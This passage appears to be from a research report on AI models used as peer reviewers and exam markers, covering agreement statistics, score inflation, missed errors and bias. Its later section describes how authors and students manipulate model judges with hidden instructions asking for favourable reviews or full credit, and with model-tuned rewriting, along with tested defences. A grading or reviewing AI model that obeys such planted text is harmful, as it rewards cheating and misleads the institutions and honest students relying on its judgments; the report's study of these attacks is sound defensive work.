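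Independent researchers found reviewers less enthusiastic. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, respondents rated the feedback 4.24 for usefulness and 3.88 for constructiveness. They were mildly positive about its relevance (4.51) and about using such a tool again (4.49). Those who hadn't revised their reviews often said the advice was redundant or dealt only with wording, and one said the reason was laziness.

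In this survey, 78.4% said they had considered revising and 56.9% said they had revised, more than twice the rate in the trial. The respondents were evidently keener than most, so their lukewarm ratings carry more weight. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. They may have needed the advice less or been less willing to take it, but a survey of 51 people isn't enough to show which.

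### Labelled model reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI's pilot gave the model a much larger role. Biswas and colleagues report that the conference used OpenAI's GPT-5 to review every paper in under 24 hours, for less than a dollar per paper. OpenAI sponsored the conference and donated the computing credits. The model's reviews did not replace any human reviewers, but senior committee members and area chairs could use them to decide which papers advanced to the second phase.

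Every paper received a model review, so there was no control group to show what would have happened without one. The evidence comes from a survey and a separate test with planted errors.

The survey collected 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and chairs, each about a particular review. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the model reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising issues the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). Respondents rated the model reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

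Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about model reviews. Authors seem likely to judge all reviews more harshly than committee members do, since most authors face rejection, and if so, the combined figures would favor the model. Biswas and colleagues also report the two groups separately, and the differences were smaller among committee members. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong feelings may be overrepresented.

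Verma also objects that the pilot does not address reviewers' private use of AI. Some of the "human" reviews in the comparison may have come largely from a chatbot, in which case the survey partly compared an elaborate model system with careless use of a simpler one.

Of all respondents, 53.9% found the model reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the model had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was that the model judged novelty and significance poorly.

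In the survey, 13.8% of reviewers and chairs said that the model review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The conference had 22,977 papers with at least two reviewers each, so the same rate among all reviewers would mean more than 6,000 changed opinions. The survey didn't establish whether people changed their minds for good reasons.

For the separate test, the team took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had a model insert 783 errors, one at a time. The AAAI system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single simple prompt. The system did best on correctness (76.4%) and worst on significance (44.8%), which fits the complaints in the survey. The stage that checked significance had caught 53.3% of the errors in that category, but some of those findings did not reach the final review.

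This shows that the multi-stage design was worth the added effort. It doesn't show how the system compares with people, because no human reviewers took the test, and the reported figures leave out false alarms. When two people inspected 35 of the planted errors, they agreed that only 22 were real errors a reviewer should mention, so the system may have been right not to report some of those it missed.

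The common fear that model reviews would invent references was largely unfounded here. The team checked 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found one real mistake, an existing paper credited to the wrong venue.

### A rule, advice or an extra review

The three conferences brought models in at different points, which affected what could go wrong. ICML's rule applied while reviewers were forming their opinions, and the organisers couldn't see what any model had contributed. ICLR's advice arrived after the reviewer had committed to a full review and scores, and the conference kept the review text from before and after the advice. AAAI's model wrote its own criticisms, but everyone could see that they came from a model.

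ICLR's approach seems the safest of the three, because it left the reviewer's first judgement intact and on record. It also offered the least help, since it would advise a reviewer on phrasing but not point out a broken proof they had missed. AAAI's approach could catch the broken proof, but it risks repeating the same mistake across every paper, and the evidence about its effect on decisions is the weakest of the three.

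Kim and colleagues report that in the 2026 experiment at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, only authors see the model reviews, and only after they have finished responding to the human ones. This cautious design lets authors say whether the model reviews contained anything useful, while keeping those reviews from influencing the human reviewers.

Kim and colleagues also asked whether ICML should try labelled model reviews like AAAI's alongside human ones. Of 1,457 respondents, 53.9% supported some form of pilot, 29.9% opposed any and 16.1% were unsure. The supporters were split between those who wanted model reviews for every submission, as at AAAI (22.2% of all respondents), and those who wanted them only for authors who opted in (31.7%).

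An opt-in pilot would be fairer to authors who object and could produce better evidence. ICML could give model reviews to a random half of the papers whose authors agreed, and use the other half as a comparison group, which AAAI lacked.

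## How model judges err when nobody is trying to fool them

The trials at ICML, ICLR and AAAI provided little evidence on whether a particular score or criticism was right. Other researchers have tested model judges against firmer standards, such as the marks of qualified examiners or errors the researchers had planted in papers. No author or student tried to fool the models in these tests, so manipulation does not explain their mistakes. Models improve quickly, so it matters which one each test used. The newest models covered here, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared.

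### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to compare a model with an examiner is to count how often they give the same mark. But this treats a miss by one mark the same as a miss by ten, and two markers who give nearly everyone full marks will often agree by luck. Most marking studies therefore report quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily and allows for chance:

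κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of scripts that got *i* marks from the examiner and *j* from the model. *E*ᵢⱼ is the expected share after shuffling the model's marks at random among the scripts. Kappa is therefore one minus the ratio of the average squared disagreement to the average squared disagreement after shuffling. It is 1 when the marks are identical and 0 when the model's marks agree with the examiner's no better than shuffled marks would.

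Suppose an examiner and two models mark six scripts, and the pass mark is 5.

| Script | Examiner | Model A | Squared difference | Model B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.67 |

Shuffling would give an average squared difference of 4.33 for Model A and 3.33 for Model B. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/4.33 = 0.77 for Model A and 1 − 0.67/3.33 = 0.80 for Model B, so the two models look about equally good.

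Model B is better for the students because it makes every pass decision correctly, while Model A fails scripts 3 and 4, half of those that should pass. Model A's marks still correlate perfectly with the examiner's (a correlation of 1, against 0.8 for Model B), because it marks every script exactly one point low. An exam board could correct Model A's marks by adding one point to every script, but it has no such remedy for Model B.

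Kappa also depends on how spread out the marks are. In a study of three British universities described below, the combined marks of three models differed from the human mark by an average of 5.2 points at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but kappa was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham, where the marks were closer together. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how well two people agree on the same scripts.

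### Marking against human examiners

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) is the largest recent test with that comparison. Two qualified examiners independently marked each of 32,534 mock GCSE answers, some handwritten. The models were given the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction.

| Subject | Kappa between the two examiners | Best model's average kappa with each examiner | Best model |
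|---|---|---|---|
| English Language | 0.65 | 0.75 | GPT-5.5 |
| Maths | 0.84 | 0.86 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

A model can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other if each examiner's mark is the right mark plus some random error. A comparison between two examiners then includes two sets of errors, while a comparison between an examiner and a flawless marker includes only one. If the examiners' marks correlate at 0.65, a flawless marker's would correlate with each of theirs at √0.65, or about 0.81. Kappa is close to correlation when markers have similar averages and spreads, so a kappa of 0.75 is roughly what you would expect from a marker who is steadier than either examiner but not perfect. It could also mean that the model shares a bias with both examiners.

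This is good evidence, with some caveats, that models could mark many GCSE answers as consistently as a second examiner by mid-2026. All three researchers work for Medly AI, which set the mock exams. They picked the best model for each subject after seeing the results, which makes its performance look slightly better than it was, and the English result comes from only eight questions. Models also differed in how harshly they marked the essays. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the most neutral and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the harshest, so switching between two models from the same company could change everyone's marks.

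*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.64 between GPT-5 and a single human marker. By these human baselines, that would be about as good as a second examiner on GCSE English essays, but much worse than one in maths.

Smaller tests gave mixed results. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) found an average kappa of 0.55 between pairs of human markers. Two open models scored 0.51 and 0.60 without extra training, and up to 0.73 after training on marked answers. *BLUEX v2* (2026) used questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Two people agreed at 0.82 on a version of kappa for yes-or-no judgements, but a model agreed with them at only 0.69 and 0.64, usually because it was too lenient. Models wrote the answers in that test, so it is weaker evidence about marking students' work.

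Models look worst on university coursework. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. The best rank correlation with the human marks was 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. Earlier studies of comparable human marking found correlations between 0.47 and 0.93, so the best model result was within the human range at Cambridge, barely within it at Nottingham and below it at Manchester Metropolitan.

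The main fault was that all three models gave marks too close to about 61 out of 100. Work that people had marked below 50 got 11.6 points too many on average, and First-class work (70 or above) got 11.9 too few, enough to turn a typical First into an upper second.

Some of this pull towards the middle would happen even with a perfect marker. A script with a very high mark has probably had some luck with its examiner, so a second marker will tend to mark it lower. For scripts that the examiner marked 10 points apart, a perfect marker's marks would differ on average by 4.7 points if two human markers correlate at 0.47, and by 9.3 points if they correlate at 0.93. The models' marks differ by only 2.5 to 3 points, so luck explains only part of the pull towards the middle.

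The obvious remedies did little. Averaging the three models barely improved accuracy, because all three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors had been independent. Neither telling the models not to bunch their marks nor giving them the university's full rubric improved any of them. Stretching out the marks afterwards restored the spread but also magnified the errors on individual assignments.

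It is not obvious why models do so much better on GCSEs. GCSE mark schemes are more specific, which probably helps, and the GCSE study had two human marks for each answer, while the universities supplied only one. Still, it seems clear that a university can't assume from the GCSE results, or from another university's, that a model will mark its students' essays well.

### Inflated scores for papers

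Models tend to give research papers higher scores than human reviewers do. Human reviewers at ICLR 2026 gave an average score of 4.3 out of 10. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that GPT-5 averaged 6.8 on papers from the same conference, while a Llama model and a Qwen model each averaged 7.9. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports averages of 7.3 for a GPT model and 6.1 for a Claude model.

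Model judges can give good and bad papers the same score, which is a more serious problem than inflating every score by the same amount, because a conference could subtract a uniform excess. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports this problem in an audit of two open models on 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. Human reviewers had given an average of 3.4 to the clear rejections, 5.4 to the borderline papers and 6.8 to the clear acceptances. With only the text to read, the models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. Subtracting three points from the models' scores would make them look more human, but it wouldn't help a conference tell good papers from bad ones.

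Alharbi tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, which were well behind the leading models by the time the audit appeared in August 2026. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested stronger, more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as reviewers of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, and all three gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. The OpenAI and Anthropic models also scored rejected papers much as human reviewers did, so not all models inflate scores. But none of the three could distinguish the papers chosen for talks, generally the strongest, from those accepted as posters, and all three used a narrower range of scores than human reviewers.

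Bunched scores can still contain information. In the October 2026 study of finance and accounting papers, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's overall scores for the finance papers averaged 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 2.4. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher, a gap an editor could reasonably ignore, was 44% more likely to reach a top finance journal within two years, a rise of 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%. This result came from averaging four runs per paper, which a busy referee is unlikely to do.

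Lu and colleagues also gave the model a published guide to refereeing, which stresses a paper's contribution. The originality and significance scores still didn't predict publication, and the overall score stopped predicting it. GPT-5 was stricter, with correctness scores 1.74 points lower out of 10 on average, but those scores predicted publication only about as well as GPT-4o's. A model's strictness seems to be separate from how well it judges, so a conference shouldn't assume that a stricter model is a better judge.

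### Flaws that models miss

Like AAAI's team, several others have planted errors in papers to see what models overlook. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors, ranging from typos to reversed conclusions, in astrophysics and machine learning papers (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). Litvak planted 100 in psychology papers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026), and Nguyen, Hao and colleagues covered eight fields (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026). *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one reasoning error, and Alharbi used 145 errors that each contradicted something else in the same paper.

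| Test | Best system | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical, which combines several models with checking tools | 70.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 inside a system called OpenAIReview | 71.6% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| *ProReviewer* | A system built on a small model | 27% |
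| Alharbi | Average of two older models told to cross-check | 22.2% |

The best systems find most planted errors, but few reviewers who privately use a model will do as well. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%. In Alharbi's audit, adding one sentence telling the models to check claims against results and figures raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%.

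Some kinds of error are much harder for models to detect than others. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, found 46.7% of the misrepresented citations because its software always opens the cited paper. No other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code, an agent that could have downloaded the cited papers, never did so.

Models are also bad at noticing omissions. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion, which assures readers that they didn't hide inconvenient results. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling the output of different systems raised the number found from 71 to 93.

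Finding more errors usually means raising more complaints. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Many of the other comments may have been right, since real papers have flaws of their own, but someone would have to check about 50 comments per paper to find out. Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false alarms on clean copies and found rates below 10% for most systems. Mathematical complaints were far less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these complaints were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers.

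No human reviewers took these tests, as was also true at AAAI, so the overall score of 71% can't be compared with human performance. It would be poor for a proofreader but might be excellent for an unpaid reviewer with five other papers to read.

### Criticisms of things that aren't there

A model can also describe material it was not given. When Alharbi gave the two older models only the text of a paper, half of their reviews described the paper's figures, although the instructions were to write "not assessable".

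Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested stronger models and had a better human comparison. They recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers published in *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) that could also read the supplementary files and code.

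| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct criticisms were important. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human on the combined measure, and the other two models were statistically tied with that reviewer. The comparison slightly favours the models because they were limited to five criticisms per paper, which encouraged selecting the strongest, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine. The models also presented their criticisms in a fixed format with supporting quotations, so the scientists could probably tell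 which criticisms came from models.

A common mistake was to complain that a paper lacked something it contained. A Claude review of a study of future air pollution in China objected that the authors hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper included an equation for the correction and several lines explaining it. Mistakes like this are harmful in peer review because they sound plausible. A reviewer who had only skimmed the methods would have no reason to doubt the complaint.

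The most frequent weakness was failure to account for a field's customs. GPT-5.2 correctly noted that a particle physics paper did not publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, but wrongly treated this as a fault. The scientist who checked the criticism explained that CERN normally keeps such material internal.

### Author identity and student groups

Alharbi also tested whether famous names affect models' reviews by giving the models the same papers with no authors listed, with authors at leading institutions, and with authors at invented, obscure-sounding ones. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and Pixtral's differed just as little. The names didn't affect how many errors the models found either.

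This is only mildly reassuring, because those models gave nearly every paper about 7, and a judge that barely responds to a paper's quality may not respond to its authors either. Better models might be more sensitive to both. Lu and colleagues found no sign that the scores in their study depended on author reputation, but they cite economics research in which some models rated papers higher when they were attributed to prominent authors.

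An author's prestige can badly bias human reviewers. In an experiment that Lu and colleagues describe, 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance manuscript when they saw only an unknown author's name, and 23% did so when they saw only a Nobel laureate's. If prestige really doesn't affect models' judgments, this is one of the better arguments for using them where reviewers know who the authors are.

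Removing names from student work doesn't rule out bias, because the writing still contains clues about who wrote it. Corsi and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which machine scores varied with students' gender, race and first language, most strongly when the model could correctly infer the student's group from the text. Williamson likewise notes that AI marking performance has varied between demographic groups.

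One finding from Corsi and colleagues suggests how a bias between student groups could arise, though they didn't compare groups. They measured 33 features of each assignment, mostly linguistic ones such as vocabulary, sentence structure and writing errors. Human marks were reliably correlated with five of these features, and the models' combined marks with 20. A student who argues well in plain or slightly awkward English could therefore get a lower mark than one who argues less well in fluent English. Students writing in a second language seem especially likely to be affected, so a university should test for this bias before using a model to mark their work.

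### Marking the same work twice

Models mark more consistently than their reputation suggests. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times with the same instructions and the randomness setting at zero. Depending on the model, between 86.7% and 99.4% of the assignments received the same degree class every time. With the least consistent model, about one assignment in eight could have received a different class just by being marked again.

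The wording of the marking prompt also affected accuracy. Across 27 versions, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. The best version for one model wasn't the best for another. If lecturers on the same course each write their own prompt, their students may face different standards even with the same model.

People would struggle to pass the same test. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recount how NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Few people would accept a model this inconsistent, although the committees did better than chance. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, it would have rejected three-quarters of those the other accepted.

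Consistent marks are only useful if they are right, though. The models in the university study gave almost the same wrong marks each time, so averaging five marks for each piece of work would have barely helped the First-class students who lost 12 points.

### Why a good average can still be unfair

Suppose an exam has 20 questions and the marker is off by one mark on each. If the errors are randomly too high or too low, they partly cancel, and the total will typically be wrong by about √20, or 4.5 marks. If the marker dislikes something about the student's style and takes a mark off every time, the total is 20 marks too low. Measured one question at a time, the two markers would be equally accurate.

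Exam boards reduce this risk by splitting each script among several examiners. Using a single model to mark every question removes that protection, and using it in every subject would spread the same error across all of a student's results.

Williamson reports a consensus in research and industry guidance that matching human marks isn't enough to establish validity. This is partly because a model can give the right mark for the wrong reasons. If most students who write fluently also understand the material, a model that rewards fluency will agree well with examiners but misjudge students who have fluency or understanding but not both.

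Human marking is still unfair to some students. A kappa of 0.65 between two GCSE English examiners means that some students get a worse mark purely because of who read their essay. A model that reduced this inconsistency would help many of them, but the number of mistakes isn't the only thing that matters.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 students are writing in a second language. Human examiners give the wrong grade to 100 students at random, including about 10 second-language students. A model gives the wrong grade to only 60, but 50 of them are second-language students. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, and the error rate for other students falls from 10% to about 1%, but the error rate for second-language students rises from 10% to 50%. If an exam board published only the overall accuracy, readers would see an improvement and miss the increase in errors for second-language students.

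## How model judges are fooled, and why the same trick works many times

Authors and students can exploit a model judge to raise their scores. They can plant instructions for the model in their work, rewrite the work in ways the model scores higher without improving it, or submit invented content that looks sound. Planted instructions have received the most attention, and institutions have rules against them. Rewriting is probably the bigger problem, because it usually breaks no rule and leaves nothing for an inspector to find.

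### Hidden instructions in papers

On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions in papers on the preprint site arXiv. Human readers saw nothing unusual, but a model given the file would receive a request for a favourable review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports a search of the site for typical phrases that found 18 such papers, one more than Nikkei had. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked for a recommendation to accept, two asked for both, and three specified which strengths to praise and which trivial faults to mention.

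Seven of the papers contained exactly the same words, so the authors evidently copied them from each other or from a common source. According to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers*, the idea seems to have started with a social-media post by an Nvidia researcher the previous November. A search for known phrases finds only the papers that reuse them, so the count of 18 is a minimum.

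One author planned to withdraw the affected paper. Another defended the practice as a way to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI. This defence has some merit, because many venues forbid reviewers to upload papers to AI tools, and there the instruction would affect only reviewers who break the rule. Lin replies that a genuine trap would expose the reviewer without benefiting the author, whereas these authors had all asked for praise. They could get a better review if the instruction worked and still claim it was a test if somebody found it. Lin's reply is convincing, especially since ICML later caught rule-breaking reviewers with hidden markers that did not raise the paper's score.

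The instructions made no difference when Lin explicitly asked a model for critical comments. But Lin also cites a 2024 experiment by Ye and colleagues in which planted text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99.

Conferences now treat hidden instructions as serious misconduct. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt to use them, successful or not. The conference may reject every submission by anyone listed as an author on an offending paper, even those who knew nothing about it, and may give offenders' names to other conferences and journals that ask. CVPR's 2026 rules class the practice as collusion, according to *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). ICLR's rules class it as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

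ICML's rule is hard on a doctoral student whose supervisor adds a line at the last minute. But if the conference excused everyone who denied knowing about it, it could rarely punish anyone. Under the rule, the conference "may" reject the other papers, so the chairs can make exceptions.

Journals have started to act too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, found a hidden instruction in a preprint on the site SSRN. The version in the journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* didn't contain the instruction, but the publisher, Taylor & Francis, still retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Sixteen months earlier, Lin had searched SSRN and found no hidden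 instructions. The trick has also spread beyond research. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a litigant had tried it in US court filings.

### Hidden instructions in students' work

Students can do the same thing, and if no person reads their answers, they don't need to hide the instruction. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added one sentence to each essay from a national exam and had a model mark the essays again. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and the largest gain was 16. The grading prompt contained no protection, so the test shows what happens when an institution takes no precautions.

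Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Important You should give me full credits!*. Five models marked 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. The researchers assumed a student who submits once, without seeing the questions in advance or knowing which model will mark the answers. The planted texts included commands written by hand, commands refined by another model, and longer texts that mislead the grader without commanding it. On average, 56.9% of attempts raised the mark.

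The models differed widely in how well they resisted handwritten commands. The commands raised the mark of every answer given to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, by an average of 40% to 83% of the full scale, depending on the set of questions. They worked on 84% to 91% of answers graded by Gemini 3 Flash, but on fewer than 10% of those graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Google and Anthropic released those two models within months of each other, so a model's age alone is a poor guide to how well it resists. Claude was much less resistant to the longer, indirect texts than to the handwritten commands.

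Li, Filippov and colleagues then tested two defences separately. They added a warning to the grading instructions, and they tried a filter, which is another model that checks each answer for planted text. The table gives the share of attempts that still raised the mark.

| Grading model | Handwritten commands, with warning | Handwritten commands, with filter | Indirect texts, with warning | Indirect texts, with filter |
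|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

The warning changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%, so there is little reason not to use it, but most of the models were still easy to manipulate. The filter worked much better, though its results are somewhat optimistic because they assume the institution can always recover the mark a flagged answer would have received without the planted text.

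The choice of filter matters a great deal. Another filter caught 95.8% of the handwritten commands but only 3.3% of the indirect texts. A university that tested it only on well-known tricks would think it was nearly perfect.

Filters also flag some honest students' answers. The better filter's published accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged about four in every 1,000 honest answers. At that rate, an exam board that filtered seven million honest answers would have about 28,000 false alarms to investigate.

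A system can also seem resistant by accident, because the planted text never reaches it. Some review systems cut long papers short, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had to make sure that one such system received its planted text before testing it. An institution that later switched to a model able to read the whole paper would lose this protection without noticing.

All these results are for models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Claude's results suggest that developers can train models to ignore obvious commands, so newer models will probably resist those better. It is less clear whether they will resist tricks their developers haven't seen. Students would struggle to conceal anything in a handwritten exam, so typed coursework is more exposed than most GCSE and A-level papers.

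### Rewriting a paper to suit the model

Rewriting a paper can raise its score from an AI reviewer without any hidden text. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper at ICML 2026, Baumann and colleagues gave a model 60 ICLR 2026 papers along with AI reviews of them, and had it rewrite each paper without human supervision or new experiments. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

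Baumann and colleagues describe the changes as mainly stylistic, but the model could alter the whole paper, and some rewrites contained interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The gain therefore comes partly from style and partly from false content, which makes it weaker evidence about style but doesn't strengthen the case for using these models as reviewers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of wording more carefully by changing only the abstract, about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. They had a model write alternative abstracts, kept those that an AI reviewer preferred, and compared eight AI reviews of the original paper with eight of the new version. They tried three styles of rewriting on 80 rejected conference papers. For about 38% of the papers, at least one style raised the score by a statistically significant amount. Among these successes, scores rose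 by an average of 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The process took about five minutes and cost $1 per paper.

Each style should pass the test by chance 5% of the time, so with three styles, luck could account for at most about 15% of the papers. A good part of the effect is therefore real. The evidence is weaker for 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, on which the team tried only one style. That style succeeded on four papers with Gemini and one with GPT-5.4 Mini, and chance alone would produce one success in 20.

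The higher scores don't seem to be a fair reward for clearer abstracts. The scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, and a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. The rewritten abstracts were also no more fluent by the team's measure. But the study assumes that expert reviewers would score both versions about the same, and a well-framed abstract can sway people too.

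In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised papers in response to AI reviews, for up to eight rounds. It could change how the work was presented anywhere in the paper, but not the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. Of more than 500 recent preprints, 75.1% gained at least one point out of ten, and the average gain was 1.21. The reviewing models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, all from 2025, so newer models may be harder to fool.

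Yang and colleagues found that emphasising a paper's strengths reliably helped it with model reviewers, while arguing against its weaknesses often backfired. Changing how the reviewer understood the paper's contribution also worked much better than polishing sentences. Venues are therefore unlikely to solve the problem by telling the model to ignore style, because a reviewer is supposed to assess a paper's claim about why its results matter.

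The defences against hidden instructions don't help here. There is no hidden instruction for a filter to find, and a ban would be almost impossible to write, since most venues let authors use models to improve their prose. Keeping the reviewing model secret would help only partly. When Li, Zhang and colleagues optimised an abstract for one model and submitted it to another, the trick worked less often, but the gains were about as large when it did.

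### Invented and padded content

A dishonest author can also invent the research. *BadScientist* (2025) describes a test in which one model wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and three OpenAI models reviewed them against a standard based on ICLR 2025 data. A fourth model looked for signs of misconduct. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of the field, cites the test as evidence that such papers can get favourable reviews. It also reports that changing only the figures can change a model's scores, so checking the text isn't enough.

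The three reviewing models are old, and stronger ones should notice more inconsistencies, but a careful fabrication may not contain any. A reviewer who sees only the paper can check whether the results fit together, but not whether anyone ran the experiment. Human reviewers have the same difficulty, and peer review has always depended heavily on trust. Models mainly make the fraud faster, because an author no longer has to spend weeks inventing a plausible study. The best defence is probably to ask for data and code and rerun at least some of the analysis, whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

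Padding is a milder version of the same problem. Yang and colleagues report that models sometimes treated a limitation as resolved when the authors had only written more about it. In the university marking study, Corsi and colleagues found that model marks varied with many more features of a student's language than human marks did. A student who knew which features those were could add them to an essay without learning any psychology.

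### Why adding more judges may not help

Institutions often protect themselves from one bad judgement by asking for several. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 10% of papers and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of them are wrong about the same paper is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

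If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if one shared weakness causes all their errors, they are wrong about the same papers, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Paying for the two extra judges then does not improve accuracy.

The error rate rises sharply once authors discover the weakness. Suppose they exploit it in a fifth of submissions, and it fools all three judges every time. The majority is then wrong about those papers and about 10% of the rest, or 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of all papers. If the conference tested the judges again on its old papers, it would still find an error rate of 10%.

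Real models fall between full independence and a single shared weakness. If every pair of judges has the same correlation *ρ* between their errors, then *k* judges are worth about this many independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 on a text-classification task, which makes its nine judges equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The figures may differ for papers and essays, but there is little reason to expect judges to be independent there.

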